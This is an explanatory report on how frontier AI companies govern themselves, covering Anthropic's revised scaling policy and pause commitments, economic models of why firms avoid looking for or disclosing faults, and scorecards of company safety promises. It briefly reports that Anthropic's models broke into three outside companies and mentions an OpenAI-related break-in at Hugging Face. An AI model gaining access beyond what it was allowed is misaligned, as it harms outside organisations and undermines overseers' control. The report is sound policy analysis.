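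An appendix about competitors contains what remains of the conditional pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

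Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which some companies can't show that their models are safe. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. Under the policy it "may" also tell the public, but it doesn't have to.

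At least 200 Anthropic employees see each risk report without redactions, and they can object if the public version leaves out too much. All staff with regular clearance saw the full text until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not on whether its decisions were good.

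### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the threshold for automated AI research. Models that speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to build safeguards. A model would reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also reach the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a major cause, and further acceleration is likely.

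Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, so two such years in one give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress.

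The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish. A company may progress faster because it hired more people or bought more chips, and nobody can rerun the year without AI to find out. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research far faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Readers of the policy might have decided that case differently.

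Evidence that Anthropic was close to the threshold built up over the following months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with the 81-fold gain needed. The uncertainty in such estimates is surely larger than that gap. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

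On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate notice on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Relying on expectations makes sense because benchmark results show an acceleration only after it has happened. But it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts.

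Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to running ambitious research projects on security, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models. It must also examine its models' tendencies systematically and publish the findings in risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own commitments. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even states could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The developer should also have controls that even its chief executive could not get around. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally, so crossing the threshold did not oblige it to stop.

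### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's, the Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal review councils, which must find the safety case adequate before general release |
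| Who can object | Staff, through the reporting channels; the trust, by requesting an outside review | Staff, through a policy on raising concerns; the board, which can reverse a decision | The reviewing council, by rejecting the safety case |
| How the policy may change | Board approves after consulting the trust; Anthropic publishes the new text and a list of changes | Advisory group recommends, company leadership decides | The company revises it as its understanding develops |

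At all three companies, the people who make the first decision work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic and OpenAI give their boards a defined role, which helps if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's trust is the most unusual of these checks, but its power to request a review doesn't let it block a release.

Anthropic's rewrite brought it closer to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already made some of their protections depend on competitors. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

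California's SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can then fine the developer only for violating the new version.

### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. Suppose three companies are equally advanced, and one stops because it can't make its next model safe enough while the other two carry on. The company with the weakest protections may then set the pace of development. The one that stopped also loses some of its ability to study the most advanced models and influence the rest of the industry. The public might then be in more danger than if that company had continued.

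Defenders also argue that promises a company can't keep on its own distort its safety work. If missing a standard means shutting down the business, staff have a strong reason to decide that the model is still below the threshold, or to interpret the standard more loosely. The rushed tests of 2024 are a mild example of a fixed rule drawing effort away from better work. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model poses serious risk without being forced to shut down. It has promised to admit this even when it believes its own share of the industry's total risk is small.

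Critics reply that people had relied on Anthropic's old promise to stop if it couldn't make a model safe. An engineer may have turned down a job elsewhere because of it, customers may have chosen Anthropic because of it, and legislators may have taken company frameworks as evidence that lighter regulation would do. None of them can easily undo those choices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives this argument some support. In it, Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected why. Anthropic gained staff and influence from its reputation for safety before it withdrew one of the promises that supported that reputation.

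The critics' other strong point is that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, so a company that drops the promise as that moment approaches has given the public little protection. And if each company promises restraint only as long as the others show it, a single reckless developer can release them all from their promises.

The collective action argument is a good reason to make a pause depend on what competitors do. It is a much weaker reason to replace specific lists of future safeguards with a requirement for a strong argument, as the same rewrite did. Anthropic's reason is that detailed lists become outdated, but it could have kept a list of minimum protections and updated it without promising to pause alone. Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether its argument is strong enough.

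### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the aim is to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the companies are so close, Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead probably did not apply. The company appears to have made this decision outside any binding rule.

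Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This pause is separate from the training delay. It limits what the public can do with a finished model, but staff may still use the model inside the company. To limit internal use as well, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly stronger model to help develop the next one.

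Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't react badly to the delay, though one morning's trading doesn't show that they welcomed it.

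The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much delay the measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is far below six weeks partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In the same model, the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

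These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only delay. Six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used them to make its weights much harder to steal. Defenders of the rewrite can cite the decision to show that a company may hold back without a binding promise. However, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one training run and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. The quoted passage refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" but gives no test outsiders could use to tell whether Anthropic has met it when training resumes.

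## Why a company may fail to look, fix or tell

Anthropic delayed its training run although no rule required it to. A company with the same freedom can decline to look for a problem, decline to fix one it has found, or fix it and tell nobody. The conflict of interest is different in each case.

The company may not yet know that its chatbot has stopped suggesting a crisis line in long conversations. To find out, staff would have to test conversations of more than a hundred messages, and most such tests turn up nothing. If this one reveals the problem, the company will have a written record that it knew of a danger to suicidal users, which a court may later read. A manager may therefore leave the test off this quarter's list, without anyone having to lie.

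A company that fixes a fault in its AI system pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to users and their families. The imbalance is even greater when the company tells the public about the fault. Other developers could then check their own systems for it, and people already harmed could learn why, but the company that disclosed it faces the lawsuits and bad publicity.

### A small model

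The numbers in this example are invented. Looking for a problem costs the company $2 million and finds one with probability 0.2. An unfixed problem costs society $100 million, of which the company expects to bear $30 million through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Fixing the problem costs $10 million and removes the harm. Disclosing it costs the company $15 million.

Suppose the law makes the company disclose whatever it finds. A company that finds the problem then pays 10 + 15 = 25 to avoid a loss of 30, so the expected gain from looking is:

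0.2 × (30 − 25) = 1

That is less than the 2 that looking costs, so the company doesn't look. If it may fix the problem in silence, the gain is:

0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4

Now the company looks, fixes the problem and says nothing. For society, looking is worth:

0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18

(This treats the cost of disclosure as no loss to society, as when customers simply move to a competitor. Counting all of it as a real loss would bring 18 down to 15.)

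| | Gain from looking | After the cost of looking | What the company does | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure compulsory | 1 | −1 | Doesn't look | 20 |
| Silence allowed | 4 | 2 | Looks, fixes, says nothing | 0 |

So a duty to disclose can by itself discourage companies from looking for problems, because it applies only to those that know of one. Legislators could also require companies to look, with an expected penalty above 1 for those that don't. Alternatively, they could raise the company's share of the harm from 30 to more than 35, so that it would gain from looking even if it had to disclose what it found, or bring the cost of disclosure below 10. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested measures close to this last option: safe harbours, which protect a company from liability for what it reports, and tiers of disclosure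 that reserve sensitive details for trusted technical bodies.

The three American state laws on frontier AI partly address this problem, because their reporting deadlines start when a company has reason to believe that an incident happened, even without confirmation. But a company that never ran a test that would have revealed the incident may have no such reason.

The result depends on the numbers. If disclosure cost only 5, looking would yield 3 under the duty and the company would look. The model also omits much of the purpose of disclosure, such as letting outsiders check that the fix works. One company's disclosure can also prompt another company to look. Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier.

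With the same numbers, the company will fix a fault only if the repair costs less than 30, while society would want any repair that costs less than 100. If the only repair is to retrain the model at a cost of 50, the company will leave the fault in place. It then has no reason to look for such faults either, since it wouldn't fix them.

### When looking makes a company easier to catch

The small model assumes that the company expects to bear 30 whether or not it has looked. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) drops that assumption. In its model, a polluter that investigates itself is more likely to be caught, because the investigation produces documents and employees know what it found.

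The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without Coors's review.

Ordinary fines can't fully solve this. Suppose, for example, with invented numbers, that a problem does 100 of harm, and the regulator catches half of the firms that have looked for it but only a fifth of those that haven't. For a firm that has looked to take the whole harm into account, the fine must be 200, since half of 200 is 100. But a firm that hasn't looked then expects to pay only a fifth of 200, or 40. Finding and fixing the problem therefore saves society 100 but the firm only 40, before the cost of the repair. If the repair would cost more than the harm, it isn't worth making, and looking only raises the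 firm's expected fine from 40 to 100.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for firms that didn't investigate. In this example, a fine of 500 would be enough, because a fifth of 500 is 100. Firms that did investigate would avoid the higher fine whether or not they fixed or disclosed anything. But a regulator often can't see how hard a firm looked, so it would have to judge from how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it and what it did to correct it.

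The EPA, the US environmental regulator, has instead lowered fines for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations handled under this policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found through normal enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17.0% of the others. The telephone company GTE alone accounted for several hundred of the self-reported violations, mostly for not telling the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Proposed fines before any reduction, a rough measure of severity, were also lower for self-reported violations.

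This fits the idea that firms report violations when doing so has few consequences for them. But the policy gave no relief for violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, and that rule alone would have kept many of the worst cases out of the self-reported group. The data also don't include problems that firms found and fixed without reporting them.

### Why silence is hard to read

According to a well-known argument, the duty to disclose is unnecessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes of apples. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have said so. If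 there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not falsify them. The buyer's best strategy is to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom had regulators in mind as well as buyers. If this held for AI, a company known to have measured how often its chatbot omits the crisis line would publish the figure unless it was the worst possible.

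The argument holds only if disclosure is free, outsiders can verify what a company discloses, and they know that the company has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that managers hold back even facts that are of no use to competitors, such as earnings forecasts, because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to tell.

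Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that any given company has measured its own. Companies that haven't measured stay silent, and their average score is 50, so a company that has measured and done badly can hide among them. The resulting cut-off is about 41. Companies that know their score is higher publish it, those that know it is lower stay silent, and outsiders rate every silent company at 41. If outsiders are 90% sure that a company has measured, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. A legal duty to run a test therefore makes a company more likely to publish the result voluntarily, provided that everyone knows the company ran the test.

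Incidents are harder to interpret than scores, because a company can prove that it had an incident but can hardly prove that it had none. Suppose that 20 of every 100 companies have had a serious incident and that 30% of those disclose it. Six companies then disclose an incident and 94 stay silent, including 14 that had one. The chance that a silent company had an incident is 14 ÷ 94, or about 15%, compared with 20% before any disclosures. In this example, silence makes an incident slightly less likely but offers almost no reassurance.

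Outsiders can sometimes tell afterwards that a company withheld information. Kwon observes in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* that if investors learn bad news on their own, and management then releases information that makes it look less bad than feared, management was probably withholding that information. Similarly, a detailed explanation from an AI company the day after a newspaper story would suggest that the company already had it, unless its staff had only just investigated.

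Real buyers are also less sceptical than the buyers in Milgrom's model. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made each of a series of decisions themselves or handed it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants given no information about quality relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, one of two measures of its quality, improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Full information worked less well than theory predicts, with participants handing only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment does not test whether companies would volunteer such information, because the researchers decided what to disclose.

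Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can be enough to make them do so, whatever the average cost. But outsiders can't work out from these occasional disclosures what a company has left out. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows of the 2026 break-ins only because the companies chose to report them. This is a fair description of the Anthropic break-ins, which nobody detected when they happened, but slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity.

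### What rivals do to the calculation

Competition can change every number in the small model. If testing delays a release and the delay costs 3, the cost of looking rises from 2 to 5, and the company stops looking even when it is allowed to keep quiet about what it finds. A repair that takes a month also costs more if a competitor launches during that month.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several of economists' models of this race. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large prize for arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms race for ever if the risk of disaster is low and don't race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before others can see a company's internal capabilities, which matches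 how AI companies work.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. It paired people in a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. Individuals playing a simple game may behave differently from a company, which has lawyers, a board and a brand to protect, but also far more money at stake.

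Rivals also affect whether a company discloses what it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders patch their systems, but it also showed competitors how good the model was. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a formal model of warnings that reach both defenders and competitors.

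In Ding's model, a lab that has found a dangerous capability decides whether to publish proof of it. A warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may infer that it is behind and speed up, which raises the risk again. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often than labs without one, even when they hold identical evidence. Ding's numerical example starts from an accident risk of 3.6%:

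| | No reward for warning | Moderate reward | Large reward | Moderate reward plus a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a hazard they have found | 3% | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other labs that do so | 5% | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 11% | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

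Paying labs to warn produces more warnings, but also prompts the rival to speed up more often, and a large enough reward makes the public less safe than if nobody could warn. A confidential channel, through which a lab warns defenders but not its rival, works much better. The rival discounts voluntary warnings because it knows that advanced labs tend to withhold them, but if every lab had to publish, it would speed up after every warning.

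Ding chose the numbers behind these percentages for illustration, so only the direction of the results is informative. In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk when they earn no reward, because a lab shares the harm from an accident and will warn only if the defensive benefit outweighs the danger from its rival. This no longer always holds if a warning protects the lab's own users while the faster race endangers other people. Ding also says that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

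Competition can also work in the public's favour. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Chatbot mistakes damage the agencies' reputations, and competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of a safer model. A legal minimum raises investment, though a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety spending never makes the AI less useful. The result for the agencies also depends on somebody noticing the mistakes, and people are much more likely to notice a wrong refund than a chatbot's failure to mention a helpline.

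### Success measured in engagement

A company that judges its chatbot by how long people talk to it and how often they return has another reason to leave a fault alone. Suppose the repair in the small model also shortens conversations and loses the company 25 in revenue. Fixing the fault then costs 35 in total to avoid a loss of 30, so the company doesn't fix it.

A company may also fail to look for problems because of what it measures. Someone in despair who exchanges two hundred messages with a chatbot every night would appear in the usage figures as one of the company's best customers. If a new version kept such users talking longer, the team behind it would probably count that as a success and see no reason to read the conversations.

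The strength of this pull depends on how the company earns its money. A company that sells advertising earns more from every extra minute of use. A company that charges a flat monthly fee spends more on computing with each extra message, but a user who talks to the chatbot every night is also less likely to cancel.

### The case for letting companies monitor themselves

Outside monitors would avoid some of these conflicts, though they would have their own if the company chose and paid them. They would also know much less than the company. Environmental regulators faced the same lack of information. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to check 140,000 points for leaks at four plants in Texas and collected between 4 and 7 million pieces of data. No agency could do that for every firm it regulates. An AI company has the same advantage over outside monitors because it has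 records of real conversations.

A company employs the people who understand its system. Freedman and Hadfield want independent bodies to check the companies' work, but they accept that most frontier AI safety expertise is currently inside the companies. A company can also act at once, while an outside body would first have to ask for the data.

Access, expertise and speed make a company good at finding and fixing problems in its AI systems, but they give it no reason to tell anyone about those problems, or to look for them if it would rather not know. Defenders of self-regulation rely on reputation, liability and the threat of regulation to provide those incentives.

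Reputation matters more to a company that expects to sell for decades than to one that will sell once. Grossman adds that a seller who can't prove quality can offer a warranty instead, which makes buyers suspicious of sellers who refuse to offer one. A warranty could work where failure is easy to see, as when a coding assistant deletes a customer's files. It would work badly for the crisis line, because it would be hard to show that a missing phone number caused a death. Concern for its reputation also gives a company a reason to fix faults without disclosing them, since admitting a fault damages that reputation.

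Liability makes the company bear more of the harm. In the small model, raising its share from 30 to 36 would make the company look for problems even if it had a duty to disclose them. But as the Coors case showed, whatever the company writes down may become evidence against it.

The threat of regulation may give companies a reason to behave well before any law applies to them. In a 2004 review of voluntary environmental schemes, Pfaff and Sanchirico reported anecdotal evidence that whatever success the schemes had depended partly on this threat. If that is right, self-regulation works best when companies believe a government will step in if they fail, and companies that lobby to remove that possibility weaken one of the main arguments for trusting them.

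## Scoring what companies promise and publish

If companies behave well partly because they fear regulation, legislators need to know how well the companies are behaving. Outsiders can't watch the staff at work, but they can read what companies publish and score it against a list of criteria.

### Turning a promise into questions

In one of their 2023 White House commitments, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Because nobody had defined "empowering", nobody could show that a company had broken this promise. The same sentence also mentions safety research, privacy and protecting children, so Wang and colleagues split it into four yes-or-no questions, called indicators. They split the other commitments in the same way, for a total of 30 indicators across all eight.

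To score 1 on the trust and safety indicator, a company had to name a trust and safety team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Amazon described training its employees on fairness and privacy but published nothing about the team's powers, so it scored 0. Anthropic also scored 0, although it had made speeding up safety work a goal for the whole company. Only Google and Inflection scored 1, for building trust and safety assessments into the steps before a launch and for letting their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users.

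Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. A 0 therefore means that they found no adequate document, and the company's team may still have plenty of power in practice.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The whole group then discussed the disagreements and settled the final scores.

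### Promises to the White House

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

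These figures don't show that signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. To measure an effect, they would have needed scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary but 23% in their detailed results, because the summary lists Palantir among the companies with zero and the detailed table gives it full marks. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero either way. The zeros aren't all comparable, because some signatories largely don't develop models, and Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models.

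Automatic points also inflated some scores. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92% because companies that produced neither received full points by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and excluding those four indicators would lower its score from 80% to 77%.

Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when another of their actions undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

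### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much companies promise in their frontier safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria to compare twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases like "we may".

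One criterion is whether a company states how much risk it will accept. Meta scored 75% because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI, which scored 50%, set a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term, and scored 10%.

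Overall, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where this imaginary company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and audit departments, so AI companies could copy them. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company would score 39%, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods for analyzing AI risks.

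The 54% figure may make improvement look easier than it is. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such a company gives up little by promising a lot if its models are unlikely to reach the danger level soon.

Internal audit was among the weakest parts of governance. Internal auditors are employees who check that a company's controls work but don't run those controls. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for putting its framework under its existing internal audit procedures. It didn't say clearly whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedures.

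No company scored above 50% on promises to halt development when safeguards fall short, and most scored 25% or less. xAI, one of the four that reached 50%, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some promises without a clear explanation:

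- In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders attack its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August the promise of outside testing had gone, and xAI wrote that it "may" notify the police.
- xAI's draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.
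- Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also dropped a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research.

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may change a promise because it has learned that the promise was badly designed. But they argue that outsiders can't tell this from backsliding unless the company explains each change. Anthropic did explain its 2026 rewrite at length. The study scored the earlier version, so Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, is for a policy no longer in force.

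### Whether the published tests describe the product

A company can publish thorough safety tests of one version of a model and then serve its customers another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders could tell. It scores nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions such as whether a customer can request an exact version and whether the company announces changes in a model's behaviour.

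The average score was 44%, and Meta scored lowest with 22%. OpenAI earned the most points, 23 out of 37 (62%). Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

Seven of the nine companies publish numerical results from safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one that was tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of product lines. Developers connect to dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months.

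Anthropic came closest. It gives its models fixed identifiers and states that it tested the final version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to look for danger, but it doesn't measure the released product. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic that the product runs with the same filters and instructions as in the tests.

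People who use chatbots know even less, because none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and a developer service discloses which dated version of a model is behind the chatbot. The same model can also behave differently depending on who serves it. Microsoft adds content filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, but OpenAI's own developer service doesn't have them.

It is technically possible to identify model versions better. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a new code. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

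Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that may discourage outside testing. Cohere forbids customers to use its service for benchmarking, which means comparing models on standard tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a company could interpret such a restriction to cover testing. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Abraham and Bucknall didn't measure how many researchers such terms have deterred.

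One person scored all the companies, and the other checked the evidence but did not rescore them, so another scorer could have produced different averages. The finding that no company links the model it serves to its tests is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for exceptions.

### Scores that researchers repeat

Scoring companies repeatedly can show how their disclosure changes, and may also cause some of that change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index first scored ten companies on 100 indicators in October 2023. Its team gathered public information and let the companies contest their scores. For the second edition, in May 2024, 14 companies submitted reports about themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that companies disclosed new information in these reports and set up internal procedures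 to prepare them.

This is fairly direct evidence that scoring can increase disclosure, since the companies wrote the reports at the request of the index's team. It doesn't show that their products became safer. Abraham and Bucknall add that disclosure about what happens after release was one of the industry's weakest areas in the 2025 edition.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators, which include results on safety benchmarks and the handling of serious incidents as well as company documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

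| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The first edition, in November 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, no other company got above a D+, and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Meta has risen from a fail to a D+ in under two years, while Anthropic's grade has barely changed.

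Small changes between editions are hard to interpret. The July edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. The reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. For the first time, xAI didn't return the institute's questionnaire, so the reviewers had less evidence about it, and it lost credit because answering the questionnaire is itself an indicator. Outsiders can't work out how much of xAI's fall came from worse conduct.

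Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could run its current products carefully and still disagree with the statement.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement, in its report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Between the two latest editions of the index, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, yet its overall grade stayed at C+. The grade averages so many things that it can hide a change many readers would consider the most important.

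### How far the choice of criteria decides the result

Companies can look quite different depending on what researchers score. The percentages below come from different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

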